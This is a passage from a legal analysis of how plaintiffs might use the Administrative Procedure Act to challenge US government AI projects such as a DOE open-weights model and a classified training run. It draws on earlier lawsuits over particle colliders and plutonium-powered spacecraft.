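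| Start of training | Only if the department approves it separately | Probably not, if it carries out the agreement | Last chance to prevent harm from training |
| Internal use | A formal approval is; everyday use is not | Arguable | Right for harm from that use |
| Release of weights | Yes | Yes | Before the upload; afterwards it is too late |

The announcement of 7 August 2026 would be hard to challenge directly. In *Fund for Animals v. Bureau of Land Management* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to review the Bureau's strategy for reducing wild horse numbers, which it had set out to support a budget request. But if an official had already signed a decision to publish the weights, the plaintiff could challenge that decision and use the announcement as evidence that it exists, much as the Guam group used the permit application.

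The agreement with Arcee is easier to challenge because it is a single arrangement with one company and presumably creates obligations. By giving Arcee access to laboratory data and scientists' help, it also arguably grants a "license" and "relief". Whether she can use it to challenge the release depends on its terms. If the department kept a right to stop publication after seeing the test results, a judge would probably tell her to wait, as in *Ohio Forestry*. If the agreement commits both sides to publishing the weights whatever the tests show, it may be the department's final decision, and she would gain nothing by waiting.

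Courts sometimes require an agency to consider later stages at an early step. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled against the administration over a planned lease of seabed for mining near American Samoa, finding that the fisheries agency "only considered the preliminary effects of the lease sale" (Williams, 2026, *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease*). The law required the government to assess the effects on protected species, but no similar law requires it to assess what people will do with an AI model.

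Arcee does the training, so starting it is not the department's act unless the department separately approves the start. Even in the classified training run, where the government's own laboratory does the work, starting the job looks like closing the dam gates. The order to train the model is the better decision to challenge. A plaintiff who fears damage from a model during training has to sue after that order and before training starts, and in a classified project she would probably not know about either event.

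Internal use is mostly routine, so if an outsider objected to scientists using Genesis-Science-1, the department could call it housekeeping, as agencies did in the Anthropic litigation. But federal security policy normally requires a senior official to accept the risk in writing before an agency runs a new information system. That authorisation is a dated decision by a named person, and it has some legal effect because the agency is not supposed to run the system without it. It would support a suit about how the laboratory uses the model, but it would not cover publishing the weights.

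The decision to release the weights is the clearest case of final agency action in the project. It ends the department's deliberations, and developers normally publish weights under a licence that gives everyone legal rights to use them. If Arcee owns the weights, those rights come from Arcee, and the department's own action is approving the release. The plaintiff would have little time to sue, because the department could approve the release in the morning and thousands of people could have copies by the evening. She would have to prepare her case in advance and ask for an emergency order as soon as she learned of the approval, or persuade a judge that the department had already made the decision in an earlier document.

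The ordinary filing deadline is a much smaller obstacle. Most APA claims must be filed within six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the period starts only when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. Someone harmed by a model in 2034 could in principle still challenge the 2027 decision to release it, but it is hard to see what remedy a court could give her.

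According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), a permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 shortened the deadline for challenging a federal environmental review to 150 days and allows only people who commented on the review to sue. Those limits make sense for a pipeline when the agency has published a study and taken comments. It is less clear how they would apply to an AI project if the agency had neither prepared a review nor invited comments.

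## Contractors, the President and the military as defendants

The APA applies only to agencies, so a plaintiff needs an agency to sue. The definition in section 551(1) of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* covers "each authority of the Government of the United States", even one inside another agency. The Pentagon therefore counts, and so does the National Nuclear Security Administration, although it belongs to the Department of Energy. Section 701(b)(1) of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2011) contains nearly the same definition for judicial review.

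Both sections exclude Congress, the federal courts, and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia. They also exclude courts martial, military commissions and "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" or in occupied territory. Under section 551, the military exclusions do not apply to Freedom of Information Act requests, so in principle someone could request records about a battlefield system whose use they could not challenge.

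The D.C. Circuit has read the wartime exclusion narrowly. Before the Gulf War, the FDA issued a rule that let the Pentagon give troops unapproved drugs without their consent in some circumstances, and a serviceman sued. In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), the court held that the exclusion did not apply because he was not challenging commands given in combat or in preparation for it. The court still ruled for the government on the merits.

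The exclusion probably covers neither the military purchase nor the GenAI.mil decision, because officials made the purchase in offices and GenAI.mil serves staff at their desks. It probably does cover a commander's use of a model to choose targets in a war. A Pentagon decision to approve a targeting model for all units is harder to classify. Like the drug rule, it is a general policy that officials adopt away from the battlefield, but the government would call it preparation for battle.

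### Presidential decisions

The APA's definition of "agency" does not mention the President. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) concerned how the Commerce Department counted overseas federal employees in the census used to divide House seats among the states. The Supreme Court held that the APA does not cover the President, because Congress would have had to include him expressly. It also held that the Secretary of Commerce's census report was not final, because the President could revise the numbers before sending them to Congress.

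Two years later, the same reasoning defeated a lawsuit to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Under a 1990 statute, the Secretary of Defense proposed military bases to close, an independent commission held hearings and made its own list, and the President accepted or rejected the whole list. The plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that the commission had held closed meetings with the Navy. In *Dalton v. Specter*, Rehnquist (1994) wrote that the commission had only made a recommendation and that the President, who made the decision, was not an agency.

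*Franklin* had left the President's actions open to constitutional claims, and the appeals court in the shipyard case relied on this when it reasoned that a President who exceeds his statutory powers violates the separation of powers. Rehnquist rejected this reasoning because it would turn every statutory claim against the President into a constitutional one. The 1990 statute also set no limits on the President's reasons for approving a list. Kovacs (2020), in *Constraining the Statutory President*, points out that under *Franklin* the President does not have to give public notice, take comments or provide a reasoned explanation, even when all of his power comes from a statute.

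A President might try to shield an AI project this way. Johnson notes that NASA needs presidential approval before it launches nuclear power sources. A President could similarly reserve the decision to release frontier models for himself, and the government would then describe the department's work as only a recommendation. But in *Franklin* and *Dalton*, Congress had given the President the final decision. If Congress gave that power to the Secretary of Energy, a court might treat the President's signature as an instruction to an agency, whose action the APA still covers.

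President Trump's Genesis Mission order leaves the Department of Energy to carry out the mission, and courts disagree about how the APA applies to an agency carrying out a president's order. President Biden had ordered a $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, and the Department of Labor issued a rule to implement it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found the rule arbitrary because the Department of Labor had not considered alternatives to $15. The dissenting judge thought that an agency does not act arbitrarily when it obeys a binding order. The D.C. Circuit had taken a similar view in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), holding that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not have to consider alternatives to the President's policy on funding stem cell research.

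A Harvard Law Review comment on the minimum wage case, *Nebraska v. Su* (2025), proposes a compromise in which the APA would not apply to choices the President makes himself under a power Congress gave him, even if an agency carries them out. The APA would apply if he leaves part of the choice to the agency, or if he tells an agency how to use a power Congress gave that agency. The Genesis Mission mostly fits the last description, because Congress gave the Department of Energy its research powers.

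Even under *Sherley*, the department could rely on the order only for what the President told it to do. The order calls for scientific foundation models, so the department might not have to explain why it is pursuing them at all. The order does not appear to require open weights or a partnership with Arcee, and the department would have to defend those choices itself.

Plaintiffs have sometimes challenged a presidential order outside the APA by suing the official who enforces it. When President Clinton barred the government from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, business groups sued the Secretary of Labor. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (1996), Judge Silberman held that a court could review the order, and the government lost because the order conflicted with federal labour law. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* has since made such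 suits harder. Even before that decision, *Reviewing Presidential Orders* (Manheim and Watts, 2019) found that the precedents gave courts no coherent framework for reviewing such orders.

### Who runs a national laboratory

In the classified training run, the agency works through a private company. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories operate this way. The government owns the site and most of the equipment, while a contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory day to day. At Los Alamos, for example, most staff work for Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. The department reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays it a fee, which usually depends partly on performance.

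The department directs the work through the contract. Officials approve the scope and budget in written work authorisations, and the contract binds the contractor to many of the department's safety and security directives. The contractor decides how to do the work, including whom to hire and, in an AI project, presumably how to design the model.

Often no outside regulator has to approve an experiment. The department largely regulates its own nuclear safety, an arrangement inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Johnson recounts that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force recommended outside regulation in the 1990s to remove the "inherent conflict of interest", but the effort stalled. The department's approval may therefore be the government's only decision on whether a risky experiment should go ahead.

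### Is the contractor an agency?

A management contractor is probably not an agency under the APA. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court held that federal grants do not make a private group's acts governmental without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which defines "agency" more broadly than the rest of the APA does, so a private body would find it even harder to qualify under the APA's definition.

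Laboratory contractors are closer to the government than grant recipients. But in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let New Mexico tax companies that managed nuclear facilities for the Energy Department, because the companies remained separate from the government and officials did not run their daily operations. The D.C. Circuit has also looked for "substantial independent authority" to make government decisions, using a test from *Soucie v. David* (1971). A contractor that carries out the department's decisions does not have that authority.

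The plaintiff can still sue the department over its own decision. A work authorisation for a training run is an official's act, so she can challenge it without showing that the contractor is an agency. Similarly, when the University of California managed the Livermore site, opponents of a biological laboratory there sued the Energy Department over its environmental study for the facility, and the Ninth Circuit reviewed that study in 2006.

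A decision is harder to attribute to the department when the contractor makes it. Laboratories may spend a small part of their budgets on research their own managers choose, although the department reviews their plans. If a laboratory trained a model with this money, the plaintiff might find only a brief approval that did not discuss the model's risks. She could argue that the department was responsible for anything it could have vetoed. A court would probably resist that argument, since it would make the department responsible for nearly everything a laboratory does, and *Heckler v. Chaney* might shield the department's failure to use its veto from review.

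### Partners and vendors

Arcee has weaker ties to the government than a laboratory contractor does. It secures its own compute to train Genesis-Science-1, and the government does not own its facilities. Federal support alone would not make the training an act of the federal government, just as American money for CERN's collider near Geneva did not give the United States control of it. The plaintiff has to rely on the partnership agreement and the department's decisions about what goes into the model.

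The plaintiff may do better to challenge those decisions. Arcee AI wrote that laboratory materials enter the programme only after the Department of Energy's "release-review process". The department says that before a final selection, reviewers check a proposed contribution's scientific fit, rights, handling requirements and technical feasibility, and whether experts and evaluations are ready. None of these criteria explicitly covers misuse, although reviewers might consider it anyway. The department expects new application deadlines every three months, so it will probably make a series of separate selections. If it accepted a collection of data on dangerous pathogens without considering misuse, the plaintiff could challenge that selection, which would be more clearly connected to the harm she fears than the partnership as a whole.

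The Genesis Mission Consortium adds another intermediary. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists "executing agreements" among the consortium's tasks and names TechWerx as its administrator. TechWerx is a partnership intermediary that RTI International, a research institute, operates for the department. If TechWerx signed an agreement with an AI company, the department could argue that it had signed nothing itself. The plaintiff would have to find the department's instructions to TechWerx or a later decision by the department to use the company's model.

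There might also be no purchase to challenge. According to Wilkinson, companies have promised the consortium $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. An agency that accepts free access to a model has still decided to use it, but it has not awarded a contract to supply it.

A plaintiff has even less to challenge when the government buys an existing model. Google developed Gemini as a commercial product, so a court order against the Pentagon could not undo its training. The remaining federal decisions are whether to buy the model and whether to approve it for particular uses. A plaintiff who fears how the military will use the model should usually challenge the approval, because a contract may give the Pentagon access without committing it to any particular use. If the Pentagon commissioned a special version for classified work,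 she could also try to challenge that decision.

### Contract claims and the Court of Federal Claims

The government may object that a suit involving a federal agreement belongs in another court. The Tucker Act lets people bring contract claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. The APA's consent to suit does not apply if another statute that allows suits against the government "expressly or impliedly forbids" the relief the plaintiff wants. The government argues that the Tucker Act forbids district courts from enforcing federal contracts.

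In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a case about teacher-training grants, the Supreme Court's five-justice majority accepted that a district court can set aside an agency's action even if the government must then pay money. But the majority thought the order protecting the grants enforced "a contractual obligation to pay money". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the majority's reasoning "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong".

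Four months later, Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. Four justices would have left the whole ruling against NIH in force, and four would have suspended all of it. Barrett voted to suspend only part, treating the guidance differently from the cancelled grants. Her opinion, attached to AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), reasoned that a policy about grants is not itself a contract and that setting it aside does not automatically restore any grant. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a court with power over the guidance also had power over the cancellations that resulted from it.

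Barrett's approach suits a plaintiff who challenges a written Energy Department policy on open weights. A challenge to the agreement with Arcee is a harder case, but the plaintiff has no contract, so the Court of Federal Claims could not hear a contract claim from her. In November 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, rejected a railway operator's $3 million claim against the Army. Bloomberg Law's *Railway Operator Fails to Get Revival of Army Contract Claim* (2025) reported that the operator's agreement was with an Army contractor, not the Army. If district courts also turned away plaintiffs without a government contract, those plaintiffs could not sue anywhere, and Congress probably did not intend the Tucker Act to have that effect.

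The Ninth Circuit considered similar plaintiffs in *Community Legal Services in East Palo Alto v. U.S. HHS*. Groups that represented unaccompanied immigrant children as subcontractors sued the Department of Health and Human Services when it ended their funding. The National Law Review reported that in May 2025 the court allowed a district court to hear the case. The Ninth Circuit later refused to rehear it, and a concurring opinion quoted by Law & Crime stressed that the groups "have no contractual relationship with the Government". Judges Patrick Bumatay and Lawrence VanDyke dissented because they considered the claims fundamentally contractual. An opponent of an AI project is in a stronger position than these groups because she is not trying to restore funding.

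The plaintiff could weaken that position by relying on the agreement's terms. Under *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit decides whether a claim is really contractual by looking at the source of the plaintiff's right and the relief she wants. A claim that the department ignored a testing clause in its agreement with Arcee depends on a contract to which she is not a party. If she instead alleges that the department violated the National AI Initiative Act, the agreement is only evidence of what the department did.

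Under a separate part of the Tucker Act, only an "interested party" can object to the award of a procurement contract (*Smith v. United States*, Fed. Cir. 2026). In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit limited that term to actual and prospective bidders, so an AI company that wanted a military intelligence agency to consider its software could not sue under this provision as a potential subcontractor. The court suggested, without deciding, that subcontractors might have claims under the APA, which would undercut a government argument that only interested parties can challenge a purchase in any court. That argument also seems weaker against an outsider who complains that a model is dangerous, because the complaint has little to do with which bidder should have won.

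### "Other transaction" agreements

An "other transaction", such as the Pentagon's prototype agreement with OpenAI, is an agreement with few fixed terms, so the parties can negotiate payment, testing and ownership of data. It is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress first gave NASA the power to make such agreements in 1958, and later gave similar powers to the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

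Courts can still review these agreements. SpaceX sued after the Air Force chose three competitors for rocket-development agreements. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims held that the agreements were not procurements and transferred the case to a federal district court in California. That court reviewed the Air Force's choice under the APA and upheld it. The Court of Federal Claims has since heard some disputes over prototypes that were meant to lead to a purchase, so competitors cannot always be sure where to sue.

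The SpaceX case is useful to outsiders because a district court applied the APA to a flexible technology agreement. But SpaceX could rely on rules about competition between companies. Agencies are drawn to these agreements because they are flexible, which also leaves outsiders with fewer legal standards to enforce.

### Suing the company

A plaintiff who cannot sue the government might sue its contractor under state law. Walter Wagner, who feared that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could destroy the Earth, sued the Department of Energy in 1999 and the laboratory's management contractor in 2000.

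A contractor does not automatically share the government's immunity, but it may have a defence. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court protected a company whose work on the Missouri River had washed away part of a family's land, because the company had done what the government validly authorised. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who survived a crash but drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

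A laboratory contractor that trained a classified model to the nuclear agency's specifications would have a fairly strong defence if it disclosed any worrying test results. Google's defence would be weaker for a defect in a general model that the Pentagon bought unmodified. Arcee's defence would probably be weak too, unless the department specified the feature that caused the harm, because Arcee designs and trains Genesis-Science-1 itself.

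Congress can take away the contractor defence. People who blamed their illnesses on radioactive emissions sued the companies that had run the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit refused to let the companies use the defence, because the Price-Anderson Act sets out a separate system of liability for nuclear incidents. No federal statute sets out such a system for AI.

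A plaintiff who wants to stop a project before it causes harm needs an injunction, and state law gives her limited help at a national laboratory. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly permits them to. The contractor could argue that a state-law order to halt a training run is direct regulation. That argument would be harder for Arcee to make, because it works on its own account and outside a federal facility. If Arcee alone decides to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, a state-law suit against the company may be more direct than an APA suit against the department, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the release threatened unlawful harm.

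## What courts decided in the collider and plutonium lawsuits

No court appears to have ruled on a suit to stop a government AI model over fears that it might be dangerous. But people have sued several times to stop federal projects they thought could kill on a huge scale, including particle colliders and plutonium-powered spacecraft. These suits are the closest precedents for the test decisions because they also involved an agency building, launching or paying for something. The plaintiffs lost most of these cases, but no known ruling rested on the discretion exception.

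### The two Brookhaven suits

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at the Energy Department's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. In 1999, when the collider was nearly ready, Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he raised another possibility, which he considered implausible. The collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. A strangelet with the wrong properties could turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, and after many years it might reduce the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across.

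Wagner sued the Department of Energy in San Francisco in May 1999. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), he asked for an injunction because of a "risk of death", without relying on a statute. Courts occasionally grant injunctions like that against private companies. Johnson gives the example of a Kentucky railway that feared landslides from a nearby coal mine. The trial judge thought a deadly landslide too unlikely to justify an order, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1946.

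The government replied that sovereign immunity barred Wagner's suit. That defence may have been weaker than it looked, because the 1976 waiver of immunity covers suits that do not seek money, and the Ninth Circuit had read it broadly in *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989). Wagner's bigger problem was probably that he had not identified a federal law the collider would break. The court never ruled on immunity and published no opinion. Wagner did not get his injunction, and the collider started in 2000.

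In March 2000, Wagner had filed a second suit in New York. This time he sued only under NEPA, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The court dismissed the case on 31 May because he had already filed a similar one in San Francisco. Neither suit produced a ruling on whether the collider was safe enough or whether a judge could consider that question.

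### How safe was the Brookhaven collider?

The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), relied mainly on theory, which suggests that dangerous strangelets do not exist and that the collider could not make them if they did. The panel also considered evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been hitting for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was no higher than about 1 in 10,000. The panel wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

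A rival team, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which was planning similar experiments. They reasoned that strangelets from collisions in space would destroy stars, and that astronomers would see the explosions. They calculated from the number of exploding stars that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million a year, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

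In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found serious mistakes in how both teams had described their results. He pointed out that running a machine for 500 million years would not be safe at a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, because the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that period would be about 63 percent. He also multiplied the maximum risks by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to calculate the average number of deaths they allowed for.

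| Analysis | Maximum risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Rival team | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so even the rival team's figure could not show that it was safe. Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths is an ordinary way to compare risks, and NASA used it for its plutonium missions, though De Rújula called it "absurd". Kent also compared the figures with British rules on nuclear waste, which require the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people to be below 1 in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole human population gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, roughly two million times lower than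 the rival team's figure.

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent accepted that the risk was zero if current theory was right, and he did not challenge the panel's theoretical arguments. He objected to the evidence from nature, which depends on its own assumptions. Gold is rare in cosmic rays, so the panel treated collisions between iron nuclei as a fair substitute for collisions between gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy. The rival team assumed that a strangelet made in space would last long enough to reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that a strangelet might survive long enough to destroy the Earth but not long enough for that journey.

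After hearing from Kent, the panel refined its calculation and reached the lower figure of 1 in 100,000. It also removed the word "comfortable" and said it took no view on how much risk was acceptable. The revised report is dated 19 May 2000, when Wagner's New York suit was still pending. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly because of the original report, and he knew of no effort to seek new approval. A court reviewing the decision under the APA could have asked whether the department had relied on a safety claim that its own experts had since withdrawn.

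The court could also have asked whether the experts had a stake in the collider. Judge Richard Posner, in a 2004 book about catastrophic risk, observed that every member of the panel either planned to take part in the collider's research or wanted its results for his own work. A plaintiff could raise a similar objection about Genesis-Science-1 because Arcee evaluates its own model, although government scientists design the tests and validate the results.

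### *Sancho v. Department of Energy*

Wagner sued again in March 2008, this time in Hawaii with a co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho, over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. They feared that it would produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a strangelet, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole) that would set off a runaway reaction. The government submitted a safety review by a CERN group that found no basis for concern about any new particles the collider might make.

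In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, argued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii that the United States had to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider. They also relied on the European Council's "Precautionary Principle" and a European Commission action plan on science and society. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed that part of the case because neither document had become part of American law, and the court then dismissed the rest.

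NEPA requires an environmental impact statement only for "major Federal actions". To decide whether a joint project is one, Gillmor looked at how much of the money was federal and how much control federal agencies had. The United States had contributed $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent. Courts had already found federal shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 percent too small. The government had also budgeted more than $60 million a year for later work on the collider, but Gillmor declined to count money it had not yet spent.

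The United States had little control either. It had helped to build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors, and it could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor concluded that there was no major federal action and that she therefore had no jurisdiction. She did not rule on the government's other arguments that the plaintiffs lacked standing, that no order could help them and that they had sued too late.

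Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?*, a comment written while the appeal was pending, described the ruling as consistent with earlier Ninth Circuit cases. It also credited publicity, including the suit, with forcing CERN to prepare a more thorough safety report. So although the plaintiffs lost, they arguably got some of what an environmental impact statement would have given them.

Gillmor acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she quoted the Supreme Court's earlier statement that policy disagreements belong in the political process. Johnson objects that this reasoning is backwards, because an environmental statement is supposed to give the public the information it needs for a political debate.

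The appeal failed for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho v. Us Department of Energy* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing. The judges wrote that he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", and that if the Earth were destroyed, the American government's failure to write a report would not be the cause. A ruling in his favour would also have changed nothing, since CERN controlled the collider and was not a party to the case. Three physicists, including Wilczek, had argued in a brief that the claim was pure speculation and that withdrawing the American money would not stop the collider, according to Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*. The court gave its reasoning in three paragraphs of an unpublished memorandum, which does not bind later courts.

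Suits in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one because CERN has immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

*Sancho* resembles the open-model project more closely than the Brookhaven suits do, because in that case the Energy Department had joined a project that someone else ran. A judge who followed Gillmor would ask who is paying for the computing power behind Genesis-Science-1 and who decides on its release. The public announcements don't make either point clear. But the department already has more influence over that model than it had over CERN's collider, since it selects outside data contributions and its scientists design the tests.

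### Plutonium in space: Galileo and Cassini

Some NASA spacecraft run on the heat from decaying plutonium-238, which is dangerous mainly if people inhale or swallow it. In 1964 a navigation satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of the plutonium failed to reach orbit and burned up. Researchers later found it in soil in both hemispheres. NASA then redesigned its power units to survive a failed launch.

In late September 1989 the Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice, the Christic Institute and the Foundation on Economic Trends (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989) sued in Washington to stop the space shuttle from launching the Galileo probe to Jupiter. They feared that an accident would scatter the probe's plutonium fuel over a crowded part of Florida. NASA had acknowledged in its environmental statement that an accident could release the fuel. The court refused to issue an emergency order, and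 Galileo took off in October. In 1990 the Florida group sued over the Ulysses probe and failed again.

Its third attempt, with the Hawaii County Green Party, produced a much fuller opinion. The Cassini probe to Saturn carried 32.7 kilograms (about 72 pounds) of plutonium dioxide, roughly 71 percent of it plutonium-238, according to NASA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Cassini Mission* (1997). The plaintiffs were worried about the launch and about the flyby in August 1999, when Cassini would pass the Earth to pick up speed. If it passed slightly too low, it would burn up and spread plutonium around the world.

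NASA put the chance of a release during the launch phases at about 1 in 360, but expected so little plutonium to escape that on average fewer than one person would die. It put the chance of a release during the flyby at less than 1 in a million, and estimated that one would cause an average of 120 cancer deaths over 50 years. Two years earlier, its estimate for the flyby had been about 5,000 deaths, by Johnson's calculation. Outside scientists estimated 200,000, 1 million and 40 million deaths. At NASA's odds, the flyby's expected toll was about 0.0001 deaths using the agency's own casualty figure and about 32 using the highest outside figure.

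NASA's risk estimates were also open to question. The agency had put the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at 3 in a trillion. A few weeks after Cassini safely passed the Earth, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii refused to stop a NASA launch. The plaintiffs had sued on 7 October, six days before the planned launch. They argued that NASA had violated NEPA by underestimating the danger and by not properly considering solar power. They also sued under a civil rights law that applies only to people acting under state law, and Judge David Ezra dismissed that claim.

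Ezra treated NASA's decision as reviewable under the APA and found that the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. NASA had studied possible accidents and their health effects, and had explained that sunlight at Saturn is only 1 percent as strong as at Earth. The plaintiffs' evidence was mostly about plutonium in general or about earlier missions. Ezra wrote that he could not "second guess the expertise of the federal agency", so he did not decide whose casualty figures were right.

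He also compared the harm on each side. The fueled rocket was already on the launch pad, and a delay would cost NASA about $1 million a day and create dangers of its own. He weighed this against NASA's low estimates of the risk to the plaintiffs. He thought the plaintiffs had created much of the urgency themselves by waiting, since they had long known about the mission.

The launch was delayed by two days, and the plaintiffs returned to court to report that a supplier had been indicted over substandard parts for the rocket and probe. Ezra accepted NASA's evidence that it had tested the parts and replaced the bad ones, but he wrote that without such evidence "this would be a different case". This suggests that a specific, documented defect might have persuaded him, even though general warnings about plutonium did not. Cassini launched on 15 October.

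Ezra's ruling on timing matters for any AI project that needs the President's approval. The plaintiffs argued that the decision became final only when the White House approved the launch on 3 October. Ezra ruled that the President is not an agency and that NASA had made its final decision in August, when it asked for his approval. He did not discuss *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, where the President's power to change the census figures kept the Commerce Department's report from being final. If other courts follow Ezra, an agency could not avoid review just by sending its decision to the White House, but a plaintiff who waited for the President's approval might sue too late.

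### Plutonium on the ground

Plaintiffs did better, at least on the legal questions, in two suits against the Energy Department over plutonium on the ground. In 1999 the department planned to send a few ounces of weapons-grade plutonium, made into reactor fuel at Los Alamos, through Michigan to a test reactor in Canada. Russia was to send a similar amount, as part of an effort to find a peaceful use for surplus material from both countries' weapons. The department had prepared a short environmental assessment and concluded that it did not need a full environmental impact statement.

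*Federal Court Rules U.S. Foreign Policy Considerations Outweigh Procedural Violations of NEPA*, the law firm Honigman's summary of *Hirt v. Richardson*, explains why Judge Richard Enslen thought the objectors would probably win their NEPA claim. The department had made the fuel rods before it finished the assessment, so it appeared to have decided in advance. It had also ignored the Russian shipment, which would pass within a mile of the American border. But the judge found the department's analysis of terrorism adequate, though not fully satisfactory.

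Enslen found that the objectors would suffer irreparable harm by losing their chance to comment, but he still refused to stop the shipment. The shipment was the result of talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, and the government warned that an injunction might lead Russia to stop cooperating. Enslen felt he had neither the authority nor the expertise to overrule that judgment. The government could make the same kind of argument about the military purchase or the classified training run, for example that a delay would help China. It would need to show only that stopping the project would do too much damage, not that the project was lawful.

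Community and watchdog groups in South Carolina, New Mexico and California got further in *Savannah River Site Watch v. Department of Energy* (2024). The National Nuclear Security Administration planned to make at least 80 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) a year, 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and 30 at Los Alamos. The groups argued that the agency had relied on a nationwide study from 2008 and had never properly studied the effects of using two sites together, or the alternatives to doing so.

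Judge Mary Geiger Lewis had earlier rejected the government's argument that the groups lacked standing, and on 30 September 2024 she ruled that the agency had violated NEPA. She did not halt the work immediately, but told the parties to try to agree on a remedy. Under a settlement in January 2025, the agency promised to complete a new nationwide environmental study within two and a half years. Until then it may not bring nuclear material into the main plant at Savannah River or install classified equipment there. Much of the construction could continue, and so could the work at Los Alamos. The agency began the new study in May 2025 by asking the public what it should cover.

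This was only a partial victory, because the agency can still choose the same plan once it has finished the study. But a federal court did review the plan and find it unlawful, even though pit production is about as central to national defence as the National Nuclear Security Administration's work gets. This is also the agency in the classified training run. It had announced its pit production plan and published documents the groups could criticise, an advantage that someone objecting to a secret AI model would lack.

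### Did any of these cases turn on the discretion exception?

None of the known rulings applied the exception. The opinions in *Sancho* and the Cassini case do not mention it, and Gillmor's list of the government's arguments does not include it.

This probably reflects the claims the plaintiffs chose. NEPA imposes specific duties on agencies, which gives courts law to apply, so the exception would have been a weak defence. Only Wagner's first suit sought to stop a project simply because it was too dangerous, and it ended without a published opinion. These cases therefore leave open whether the exception would protect an agency from a claim that its experiment is unreasonably risky when no statute requires it to study or limit the risk.

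| Case | Outcome | Ground | Discretion exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (1989) | Emergency order refused | Not given in the later Cassini opinion | Not known |
| Cassini (1997) | Injunction refused | NASA had taken a "hard look", and delay would do more harm | Not mentioned |
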